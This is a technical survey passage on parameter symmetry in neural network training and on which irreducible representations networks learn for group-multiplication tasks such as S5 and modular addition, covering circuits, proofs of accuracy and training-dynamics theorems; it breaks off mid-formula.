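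The cleanest evidence that noise pushes training toward symmetric weights comes from small models without weight decay. Ziyin trained a linear model with 200 inputs on one example at a time for 100,000 steps. With ordinary weights, the model's weights did not go to zero at any learning rate. When each weight was a product of two parameters, more weights went to zero at higher learning rates. In a second experiment, a product of two 200 × 200 matrices lost rank when the noise was strong. Adding the identity to each matrix removed the rotation symmetry between them, and the model kept full rank.

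Chen and colleagues also trained two larger image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was less than 10% of their norms. They found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in some layers but little merging in others. Higher learning rates usually left a smaller share of independent neurons. In VGG-16, one of the sharpest drops in this share came where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that the network didn't need the extra width. They plot these shares layer by layer and give no figure for a whole network.

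All of these runs used a weight decay of 0.0005, which makes it hard to credit the noise. Even the comparison of learning rates does not isolate it, because each step of weight decay shrinks the difference between two neurons by a factor of 1 − ηγ. Over 100,000 steps, that alone reduces the difference about 150-fold at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 1.6-fold at 0.01. (Momentum, which these runs also used, would widen the gap.)

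Chen and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed and gave some images random wrong labels, and more wrong labels led to more merging. This is better evidence for the role of noise, although wrong labels also weaken the signal that keeps neurons different from each other. They also varied the batch size. Smaller batches are noisier and should act like a higher learning rate, but the number of independent neurons changed in complicated ways. They suspect this is related to how batches are drawn and to random changes to the training images.

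Ziyin's experiment with ResNet-18 suggests that weight decay could push training toward symmetric weights. Ziyin measured how strongly 128 neurons near the output were correlated in their responses to 2,000 test images. The table compares this experiment with the two runs that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their clusters.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Steps | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
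| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.0005 | Large clusters of near-identical neurons in some layers |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | The same |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (Ziyin) | 0.1 | about 39,000 | 0.001 | Blocks of neurons that respond alike |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (Ziyin) | 0.1 | about 39,000 | 0 | Such blocks are rare |

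The last two rows have the same learning rate and batch size, so noise alone did not produce the blocks at these settings. But neurons that respond alike need not have identical weights, so the comparison is indirect.

Ramachandran and Sra suggest that merging happens in sudden steps, with whole groups of neurons joining at once. They trained 32 units with weight decay, either in a single layer or in a binary tree, where pairs of units form larger units that are also interchangeable. The tree merged all its units into one cluster in 47% of runs, while the single layer stopped at two clusters. They also measured the forces between pairs of neurons in a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, while it learned modular arithmetic with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Their condition for trapping held at only 50 to 62% of the checkpoints, so the pull was not guaranteed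 at many points in training.

### Small starting weights

If all weights start close to zero, the neurons are nearly identical, and the network begins near a highly symmetric saddle that it takes a long time to escape. If the displacement s along the escape direction starts at s₀ and the curvature is −κ, then s = s₀e^(κt), and s reaches 1 after time log(1/s₀)/κ. Each thousandfold reduction in the starting weights adds 6.9/κ to the escape time.

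The linear network that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved shows how this produces stages. Suppose its data contains three patterns of strength 4, 2 and 1, and the network starts with a strength of one millionth for each. With τ = 1, the equation da/dt = 2a(s − a) from before, where s is again the strength of a pattern, gives these times:

| Strength of pattern | Time to learn half of it | Time if the start is 1,000 times smaller |
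|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 10.4 |

The loss falls in three steps with plateaus between them. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle where the weights for the patterns it hasn't yet learned are almost zero. Flipping the signs of a pattern's weights in both layers doesn't change the output, and the flip leaves weights of exactly zero unchanged. Learning the pattern breaks that symmetry. Small starting weights therefore favour symmetry only in the sense that the network stays close to it unless breaking it lowers the loss and training lasts long enough.

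In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a nonlinear student network. Its neurons started about 10⁻⁴ apart on average, and the loss dropped fastest around when pairs of neurons separated. They propose that training in general is a series of jumps between symmetry groups. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that symmetry controls what the network learns. A network whose neurons are all alike can compute very little, so neurons have to separate whenever it learns something more complicated.

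Gradient noise adds a minimum strength that a pattern needs to survive training. In the same kind of linear network, Chen and colleagues calculate that any pattern weaker than ηζ²/2 collapses to zero, however long training continues at learning rate η. This can help if the weak patterns are mostly noise. In their simulations, student networks trained with more gradient noise did better on new data after the learning rate dropped.

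They found something similar in VGG-16 and ResNet-18. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps. Yet networks that stayed at that rate for up to 40,000 steps before it fell to 0.01 had fewer independent neurons at the time of the drop and ended with higher test accuracy. Their explanation is that the longer phase brings neurons closer together, so the neurons need more time to separate. This fits the escape-time formula, but other effects of a long phase at a high learning rate could also have improved the accuracy.

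### When symmetry does harm

Many symmetric points are saddles, and training eventually escapes them when noise and weight decay are small. A network that stays at a symmetric point may fit the data badly. In the earlier example with the product uw, a weight decay of 1 leaves the output at zero when the target is 1.

In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST in which some hidden neurons began as exact copies. Both SGD and Adam got stuck, and networks that started with more copies stayed more limited. Because the networks started at symmetric points, this shows that training gets trapped there, but not that it moves toward them from other weights.

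The paper also introduces a remedy, syre, which replaces the usual penalty γ|θ|² with γ|θ + θ₀|², where θ₀ is a fixed random vector. Weight decay then pulls identical neurons towards different values. With syre, the number of copies at the start no longer affected the result. Syre changes only the penalty, so the network's output keeps all its symmetries and the method works only with weight decay.

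Collapse can also make new tasks harder to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Ziyin trained linear models on ten tasks in a row. The number of weights with zero gradient rose steadily when each weight was the product of two parameters, but not with ordinary weights. Adding slight noise to every gradient fixed the problem, as did shifting each weight by a small random constant. The added noise helps because, unlike batch noise, it does not vanish at the symmetric point. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) connects this kind of collapse to networks that become hard to train before their accuracy drops.

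Removing symmetries from a network or its loss changes what the network learns. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, images of the same class end up with almost the same representation near the output, an effect called neural collapse. When Ziyin and colleagues removed the permutation symmetries, these representations stayed noticeably different. They conclude that neural collapse requires permutation symmetry. A single architecture and data set can't establish that, particularly if the removal method also changes the weight decay, which affects neural collapse too. The researchers acknowledge that symmetry alone isn't enough in most of their examples and usually acts together with weight decay or noise.

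Lim and Putterman (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, changed the architecture to reduce its symmetries. In standard networks, the weights halfway between those of two trained networks often work badly, because different neurons may play the same role in each. In the networks with fewer symmetries, the loss stayed low along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's, even though the neurons had not been matched up first. Bayesian training also became faster and more effective.

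### What merged neurons compute

A symmetry between hidden neurons is a sign of redundancy, but it doesn't show whether their features are invariant. If two neurons both measure the brightness of the top-left pixel in a 2×2 image and have the same outgoing weights, swapping them leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the weights have a nontrivial stabiliser. But the feature is not invariant under rotation, and its orbit still has four elements. If one neuron instead measures the top-left pixel and the other measures total brightness, the stabiliser under swaps is trivial, although the second feature is fully invariant.

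Weight symmetries that also permute the inputs are more informative. In the pattern with stabiliser ΔS₅, the first neuron has weights (α, β, β, β, β, γ), so permuting the middle four inputs does not change its response. This invariance reflects a task in which all inputs play the same role. Noise, weight decay and small starting weights can make neurons merge or disappear even when the task has no such symmetry.

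## Which features do networks learn when the task is a group operation?

To study learned features directly, researchers have trained networks to predict the product of two elements of a finite group. Representation theory gives a complete list of the irreps a network could use, so researchers can train many networks and count how often each irrep appears. For the permutations of five objects, the irreps that permute the fewest vectors appear most often, as an account based on small orbits would suggest. A likely reason is that they need fewer neurons. Results for two other groups fit this account less well and suggest that the dimension of an irrep matters too.

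### The task

A group with n elements has a multiplication table with n² entries. Researchers typically train the network on a random 40% of the entries and test it on the rest. Each element is only a label, so the input doesn't show whether the elements are hours on a clock or permutations. These networks usually grok, memorising the training entries long before they get the others right.

Most of this work uses one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Neuron i has a number lᵢ(x) for each possible first element, a number rᵢ(y) for each possible second element, and a number uᵢ(z) for each possible answer. The score of answer z is

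f(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where b(z) is a constant for each answer. The network picks the answer with the highest score. For a group of 120 elements, each of the functions lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ is a list of 120 numbers, and the question is what patterns these lists have after training.

### Adding on a clock

The simplest case is modular addition, or addition on a clock. With 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer does this. It represents each hour a by the waves cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few frequencies k, and gives each candidate answer c the score

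Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at c = a + b. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds terms with several frequencies, each of which gives high scores to different wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues describe a trick, which Yip and colleagues discovered, for getting such a score out of ReLU neurons. Let α, β and γ be the angles 2πka/113, 2πkb/113 and 2πkc/113. For any phase φ,

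cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) · cos((α + β)/2 + φ).

Suppose each neuron applies ReLU to the left-hand side with its own phase, the phases are spread evenly round the circle, and each neuron's output weight is cos(γ + 2φ). With enough neurons, the sum is then proportional to

|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ).

The second factor is the desired wave. The first factor is close to zero when a and b are about half a turn apart at that frequency, which is another reason to use several frequencies.

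Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained four one-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and found 10 to 15 frequencies in each. Some of these are by-products, because a ReLU turns a wave of frequency k into one that also contains frequency 2k. One network, for example, has the pairs 7 and 14, 22 and 44, 24 and 48, and 25 and 50. Four Transformers used three or four frequencies each. The frequencies varied between random initializations.

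Small orbits can't explain which frequencies a network learns, since every nonzero frequency has an orbit of size 113. Nothing else about the task can explain it either, because multiplying every hour by a fixed number turns one frequency into another and only relabels the hours. Testing whether networks prefer some irreps to others requires a group whose irreps differ by more than a relabeling.

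### Permutations of five objects

The group S₅ of all permutations of five objects has 120 elements. Here xy means applying y first, then x. S₅ has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The trivial irrep assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard irrep is the four-dimensional one that permutes five evenly spaced vectors. Multiplying each of its matrices by the sign of the permutation gives the other four-dimensional irrep, called sign-standard.

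Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks multiply permutations in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) for some irrep ρ.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. Give each answer z the score tr ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries.

This sum is called the character of ρ. It is largest when the matrix is the identity, as it is when z = xy. For the standard irrep, the character is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The table shows the resulting scores, depending on which permutation separates z from the right answer:

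| Permutation separating z from xy | Standard | Sign | Standard + sign | Sign-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (z is right) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| One swap | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| A cycle of three | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate swaps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A cycle of four | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A cycle of five | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A cycle of three and a swap | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| **Lead over the best wrong answer** | **2** | **0** | **3** | **3** |

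The sign irrep can't solve the task alone, because 60 permutations share each sign. But adding it to the standard irrep raises the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3, because it lowers the scores of answers one swap away from the correct one.

Chughtai and colleagues' main example is a network with 128 hidden neurons that learned exactly these two irreps. The standard irrep accounted for 119 neurons and the sign irrep for 7, while the other 2 were always off. The network's input and output matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120 (16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix, plus 1 for the sign). The two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(xy) component from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from treating all answers as equally likely.

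The second step is the weak point of this reading, because a layer of ReLU neurons adds its inputs before applying the nonlinearity, and it isn't obvious how it could multiply two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues show how the multiplication works for the sign irrep but leave the larger irreps mostly unexplained.

### The sign circuit

For the sign irrep, multiplying matrices means multiplying +1s and −1s. Wu and colleagues give a version with two neurons. One computes ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) and the other computes ReLU(s(y) − s(x)), where s(x) is the sign of x. Both have output weight −s(z), and the constant b(z) is s(z).

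| Signs of x and y | First neuron | Second neuron | Score if z is even | Score if z is odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x even, y odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| x odd, y even | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The circuit scores each candidate answer z as s(x)s(y)s(z), where s is the sign of a permutation, although no neuron multiplies its inputs together. The product of two permutations is even exactly when their signs are equal, so the half of the answers with the correct sign always scores higher. Chughtai and colleagues often found a version with four neurons, which doesn't need the constant.

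### Neurons that are constant on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the networks store or multiply irrep matrices. Instead, they found that a typical neuron's input takes only a few values and is constant on each coset of some subgroup.

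Their example assigns the numbers v₁, …, v₅ = 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 to the five objects. If y sends object 1 to place k, and x sends object m to place 5, the neuron tests whether xy sends 1 to 5 by computing ReLU(vₘ − vₖ). When m = k, the product sends 1 to 5 and the neuron is off. If the neuron is on, the product does not send 1 to 5, and the output weights lower the score of every answer that does. Because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron is also off for some products that don't send 1 to 5, and the network needs other neurons to cover those cases.

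The second input depends only on where y sends object 1. The 24 permutations that send it to a given place form a coset of the subgroup that fixes object 1, so the input takes five values, one for each coset.

Stander and colleagues checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 subgroups of S₆. For over 99.2% of neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations, and the variation within cosets was usually close to zero. Removing the neurons that failed this test did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

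They also explain why the scores resemble characters. The number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus one, is exactly the standard character in the table above. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two readings apart.

Stander and colleagues say they have no explanation for why each neuron used only one irrep, which is puzzling under the coset interpretation. Most subgroups of S₅ correspond to several irreps, so a function that is constant on the cosets of such a subgroup would normally be a mixture of them.

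### Five vectors and 25 neurons

Wu and colleagues found that both readings describe the same neurons. For the standard irrep, take the five vectors

b₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), b₂ = (−0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), and so on.

A permutation that sends object 1 to place 3 also sends b₁ to b₃, so these vectors form a ρ-set. Since 4! = 24 permutations leave b₁ unchanged, its orbit has 120/24 = 5 vectors. The coset neuron's values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 are the dot products of the five vectors with a fixed vector a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4).

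The full circuit has one neuron for each pair (i, j), to check whether the product sends j to i. Writing x⁻¹(i) for the object that x sends to i, this neuron computes

ReLU(v at x⁻¹(i) − v at y(j)).

Its output weight is −bᵢ · ρ(z)bⱼ, which is −0.8 for answers z that send j to i and +0.2 for all others.

To see that this works, add up the 25 neurons for some answer z. As i and j run over all pairs, the neurons compute ReLU(vₘ − vₖ) once for every pair m, k, and these values always add up to 40. If every output weight were 0.2, the score would be 8. But five of the pairs have z(j) = i, and for these the weight is lower by 1, so the score is

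8 − (the sum of those five neurons).

All five neurons are off for the right answer, which scores 8, while at least one is on for any wrong answer. The best wrong answers score 6 and the worst scores −4.

These numbers are the same for all 14,400 questions because the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the permutation that separates z from the right answer. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. The architecture doesn't enforce it, so the network must learn it during training.

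The circuit supports part of each earlier reading, because the function that sends y to the number at y(j) is both constant on cosets and a combination of entries of the standard irrep's matrices. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set in this way. This result describes the neurons precisely but doesn't explain why training makes each neuron use a single irrep.

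It also shows that characters only partly account for the network's scores. In the circuit above, an answer that differs by one swap scores from 0 to 6, depending on which objects are swapped, whereas the standard character has the same value for all swaps. The character accounts for 53% of the variance of this circuit's scores. This could help explain why the characters accounted for between 39% and 85% of the variance in Chughtai and colleagues' four smaller-scale runs on S₅.

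### Which irreps do networks prefer?

The same construction works for other irreps, but the number of neurons changes. In the sign-standard irrep, an odd permutation also reverses the vectors, so it can send b₁ to −b₃. The orbit of b₁ then contains all five vectors and their negatives. The stabiliser consists of the 12 even permutations that fix object 1, which gives an orbit of 120/12 = 10 vectors. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of these vectors, or 10² = 100 neurons.

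By the orbit-stabiliser theorem, the number of neurons is (|G|/|stabiliser|)², so the vectors with the largest stabilisers give the circuits with the fewest neurons. The table lists the smallest ρ-set for each irrep of S₅, from Wu and colleagues, and how often Chughtai and colleagues found that irrep in 50 networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Order of stabiliser | Neurons for a full circuit | How often networks learned it |
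|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 120 | none | Not useful |
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 60 | 2 | Most often, with standard |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 24 | 25 | Most often, with sign |
| First 5-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 20 | 36 | Less often |
| Second 5-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 12 | 100 | Less often |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 12 | 100 | Less often |
| 6-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 6 | 400 | Never |

(Wu and colleagues print 12 for the second five-dimensional irrep, but its stabiliser of order 12 gives an orbit of 10, which agrees with another table in their paper.)

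Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer low-dimensional irreps, and were surprised that they preferred standard to sign-standard. The two have the same dimension, and sign-standard performs better for the same total weight size. This is because, according to the character table, the correct answer leads the best wrong answer by 3 with sign-standard and by 2 with standard. Orbit size explains the preference, since the standard irrep needs 25 neurons and the sign-standard irrep needs 100. Wu and colleagues conclude that networks learn irreps more or less often depending on the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the dimension.

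Every network in Stander and colleagues' experiments had at least a few neurons based on the subgroup that fixes a single object. Networks that relied mainly on one subgroup generally used this one. In S₅ it has 24 elements, which makes it the largest subgroup that a network could use alone to solve the task.

The evidence for the ordering is weaker than the table may suggest. Dimension also predicts much of the order, so the conclusion depends mostly on the comparison between the standard and sign-standard irreps. Chughtai and colleagues also describe the two five-dimensional irreps and the sign-standard irrep as about equally common. But if orbit size alone determined how common an irrep is, the first five-dimensional irrep, with six vectors, should be nearly as common as the standard irrep and clearly more common than the two with ten.

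Networks never use the trivial irrep, even though it has the smallest orbit, because it is as uninformative as the blank image in the 2014 account.

### Testing the circuit with proofs

How can one tell whether a description of a network is complete? Wu and colleagues' test was to turn the description into a guarantee about the network's accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S₅, each with 128 hidden neurons. For each one, a program did the following:

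1. It built an idealised network that follows the ρ-set circuit exactly.
2. It calculated the idealised network's lead over the best wrong answer. One question is enough, because the lead is the same for all of them.
3. For each question, it calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counted the questions where the lead was larger than that limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

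The result can understate the accuracy but never overstate it, even if the description is wrong. A poor description gives a low guarantee. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every question.

The networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. A program based on the ρ-set description guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and its mean guarantee was 50.4%. Its guarantees were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. This doesn't refute the coset reading, which leaves many of the weights unspecified, so the guarantee had to cover the worst case for those weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the coset program's assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

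They found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not fit the description. In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, so the lead differed between questions. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs (i, j) were missing. These two kinds made up 45% of the networks, and the mean guarantee for the rest was 91.7%.

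The proofs are more informative than some earlier tests. Stander and colleagues intervened in their networks in several ways, such as replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which reduced the loss from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³. They took the results as support for the coset interpretation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the networks cannot be using cosets in this way. Yet every intervention changed the loss in the same direction as on S₅.

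The ρ-set circuit explains the result with the absolute value. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, each neuron's output has a linear half and an absolute-value half. The five vectors add up to zero, so the linear halves cancel in the sum over the 25 neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles every score. In the example above, the lead rises from 2 to 4.

### Do networks choose the cheapest circuit?

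The 2014 argument was that a random search finds a large stabiliser sooner. For group operations, a simpler reason to expect large stabilisers is that their circuits use fewer neurons. A full circuit for the six-dimensional irrep would need 400 neurons, so it cannot fit into a network with 128. Chughtai and colleagues also noticed that small networks sometimes dropped the sign irrep late in training, apparently freeing capacity for a larger irrep that generalised better.

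Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on S₅ with 32 to 256 hidden neurons and saw no noticeable effect of size on which irreps the networks learned. If the number of neurons were the only limit, wider networks should have learned more of the irreps that need many neurons. A network with 32 neurons has room for only the sign and standard circuits, while one with 256 could also hold two circuits of 100 neurons each. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the smaller networks often failed to generalise, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

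A more basic problem is that networks can use an irrep without building the full circuit. One of Chughtai and colleagues' 128-neuron networks used the sign, standard and sign-standard irreps and a five-dimensional one. Full circuits for all four would need at least 2 + 25 + 100 + 36 = 163 neurons. The gap is larger for the 113-hour clock, where the smallest ρ-set for any frequency has 113 vectors, so a full circuit would need 12,769 neurons. The networks learned the task with 128, because a limited number of phases is enough to approximate the sum over the whole circle.

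Wu and colleagues suspect that the S₅ networks with missing pairs do something similar, approximating the full sum with fewer terms. If so, the number of neurons an irrep requires may depend on its dimension as well as its orbit, because a sum over a circle or an ordinary sphere probably takes fewer points to approximate than a sum over a sphere in nine dimensions.

### Other groups and architectures

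Two other groups in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments help separate orbit size from dimension. The first is A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, which is also the rotation group of an icosahedron. The smallest ρ-set for each of its three-dimensional irreps consists of the icosahedron's 12 corners. These irreps have the lowest dimension of any useful irrep of A₅ but the largest orbits.

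| Irrep of A₅ | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a full circuit | One-hidden-layer networks (of 4) | Transformers (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (dimension 4) | 5 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Dimension 5 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| First of dimension 3 | 12 | 144 | 4 | 3 |
| Second of dimension 3 | 12 | 144 | 3 | 3 |

The three-dimensional irreps appeared more often than the five-dimensional one, although their orbits are twice as large. Dimension alone doesn't fit the results perfectly either, because the standard irrep appeared in every one-hidden-layer network.

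The second group, S₆, permutes the ten ways of splitting six objects into two triples, which gives one of its nine-dimensional irreps a ρ-set of ten vectors. The smallest ρ-set of its five-dimensional sign-standard irrep has 12 vectors. The sign-standard irrep appeared in three of the eight networks, while the nine-dimensional irrep appeared in none. If orbit size determined which irreps networks learn, the nine-dimensional irrep should have appeared at least as often as the sign-standard one.

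In both cases, the networks tended to learn the lower-dimensional irrep rather than the one with the smaller orbit. With only eight networks per group, these results are suggestive at best, but they make it doubtful that the ordering on S₅ holds generally. A combination of dimension and orbit size would fit all three groups better.

Architecture seems to matter as well. Chughtai and colleagues' Transformers had 512 hidden neurons after the attention layer, four times as many as the simpler networks, yet they learned fewer irreps. On S₅, two of the four Transformers used sign-standard and two used standard. Using 100 neurons may constrain a larger network less, which would explain the result, but four runs are too few to establish this.

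Wu and colleagues tested the circuit on other groups, but not the ordering. They obtained useful guarantees for some networks on S₄ and A₅, but 48% of the S₄ networks and 78% of the A₅ networks did not fit the description. Missing pairs were much more common than on S₅. They observe that this happens more when the ρ-sets are large compared with the group. They have only preliminary results for groups with irreps that need complex numbers.

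Three papers from 2026 support the general picture. *Sequential Group Composition* extends the task to products of more than two elements and to networks with polynomial nonlinear steps. In its solutions, the matrix that describes how a neuron uses an irrep has rank one, so two vectors determine it. The paper notes that this is essentially Wu and colleagues' main claim, in which the two vectors are a and a member of the ρ-set. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies training on arbitrary finite groups. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* uses deeper Transformers, with two blocks, on S₅, a group of rotations and reflections called D₁₆, and several groups in which order doesn't matter. It finds that analysing the activations in a basis that suits the task, here the groups' irreps, reveals the learned structure earlier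 in training.

No later work seems to have repeated the count of irreps on S₅ or tested the ordering by smallest ρ-set on new groups.

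## What decides which group representation a neuron learns?

Counting the irreps in trained networks shows which ones they learn most often, but not why. Three papers prove theorems about the cause for networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron in such a network learns a single irrep. Which irrep it learns depends on the neuron's random starting weights, the irrep's dimension and how the group elements are encoded as numbers. It does not depend on orbit size, and an experiment on the integers modulo 15 supports this. The theorems do not explain why ReLU networks learn neurons that are constant on cosets, or why they learn the standard irrep of S₅ more often than sign-standard.

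### The energy of a neuron

The most detailed account of training is *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by He, Wang and colleagues. As before, each neuron has three lists of |G| numbers: l(x) for the first element, r(y) for the second and u(z) for the possible answers. It adds

a · u(z) · (l(x) + r(y))²

to the score of answer z, where a is a small positive number. The network trains on the whole multiplication table. In the first stage, a stays fixed and each list keeps a length of 1, so gradient flow changes only the lists' directions. In the second stage the lists are frozen and only a changes.

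Because a is small, the network at first gives all answers nearly the same probability. Lowering the loss then amounts to raising the score of the right answer above the average score. Scores are sums over neurons, so each neuron trains as if it were alone, and it climbs the quantity

Σ (u(xy) − ū) · (l(x) + r(y))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs x, y, and ū is the average of u.

Expanding the square gives l(x)², r(y)² and 2l(x)r(y). For a fixed x, the product xy runs through the whole group as y varies, so u(xy) − ū adds up to zero and the l(x)² term drops out. The r(y)² term drops out for the same reason. Up to a constant factor, what remains is the neuron's energy:

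E = Σ l(x) · r(y) · (u(xy) − ū).

The energy is high when u(xy) tends to be large wherever l(x)r(y) is large.

### Why only one irrep survives

On a clock with an odd number of hours, we can write each list as a sum of waves. Suppose that the waves of frequency k in l, r and u have amplitudes A, B and C and phases α, β and γ. Their contribution to the energy is proportional to

A · B · C · cos(α + β − γ),

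and waves of different frequencies contribute nothing together. Training turns the phases until γ = α + β, where the cosine is 1.

Increasing the amplitude at one frequency then leaves less for the others, because each list has a fixed norm, which limits the sum of its squared amplitudes. The energy, however, depends on products of three amplitudes. Suppose that all three lists have the same relative amplitude at each frequency, with the squares adding up to 1. The energy is then proportional to the sum of the cubes, which is 1 for a single frequency and 2 × 0.707³ = 0.71 for two frequencies with equal amplitudes.

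In suitable units, gradient flow changes each amplitude at the rate

ds/dt = s(s − E).

With amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6, the energy is 0.512 + 0.216 = 0.728, so the first amplitude grows and the second shrinks. The gap widens until only the first is left. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a lottery, because when the phases start out aligned, the frequency with the largest starting amplitude wins. They prove that the losing frequencies die away exponentially fast. (With complex numbers, a real wave of frequency k on an n-hour clock consists of two conjugate irreps, k and n − k, so the theorem says that a neuron keeps one irrep and its conjugate.)

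### Why the matrices have rank one

An irrep ρ of dimension d contributes tr(Mρ(g)) to a list, where M is a d×d matrix of coefficients. The energy now contains a product of three such matrices, one for each list. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space in perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the three matrices line up, the energy depends on the sum of the cubes of their singular values, while the fixed length limits the sum of the squares. As with frequencies, only one singular value stays nonzero, so the matrices become rank one.

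For example, suppose each of a neuron's lists were the character of the standard irrep of S₅. The coefficient matrix would have four equal singular values, and the neuron would have half the energy of a neuron with rank-one matrices. So single neurons need not look like characters even when the network's scores do.

After training, and up to positive factors, the lists have the form

- l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a
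- r(y) = aᵀρ(y)c
- u(z) = bᵀρ(z)c

for three vectors a, b and c. The two input lists share the vector a, which is what makes matrix multiplication possible. Take d neurons with the same b and c whose vectors a are perpendicular and of length 1. Then

Σ (bᵀρ(x)a)(aᵀρ(y)c) = bᵀρ(x)ρ(y)c = bᵀρ(xy)c,

where the sum runs over the d vectors a. Each product l(x)r(y) comes from a pair of neurons, because (l + r)² − (l − r)² = 4lr. This explains how neurons that only add their inputs before squaring can multiply matrices. Wu and colleagues had already observed the same pattern in ReLU networks on S₅, where the output matrix was close to a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices.

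The proof rules out every other place where training could settle. Points with several irreps, or with a higher rank, are saddles, because shifting a little weight towards one part raises the energy. Training from a random start avoids them with probability one. Training also can't settle at negative energy, because the differences between the lists' squared sizes at each irrep would then grow without limit, and the fixed lengths make this impossible. The only exceptions are starts where these differences are exactly zero, which have probability zero.

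He, Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on a group of 21 elements with irreps of dimension 1 and 3. In the 20 neurons they show, almost all the weight lay on one irrep and its conjugate, and the ratio of the second singular value to the first fell towards zero.

### What the theorem assumes

The result is exact only for the simplified loss, which approximates the real loss when scores are small. Under the real loss, the weights follow nearly the same path over any fixed training time if a is small enough. The theorem does not cover how neurons affect each other once the scores have grown.

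The full table also matters, because the squared terms drop out of the energy when every x appears with every y. With only part of the table, as in most grokking experiments, these terms would not cancel exactly. He, Wang and colleagues leave open the case of separate training and test data.

A network of single-irrep neurons also has to give the right answers. They prove that a wide enough network does so for Abelian groups, where the order of composition doesn't matter, provided that no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. On a clock, this means an odd number of hours. The score of answer z is then close to

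2 · [z = x + y] + [z = 2x] + [z = 2y],

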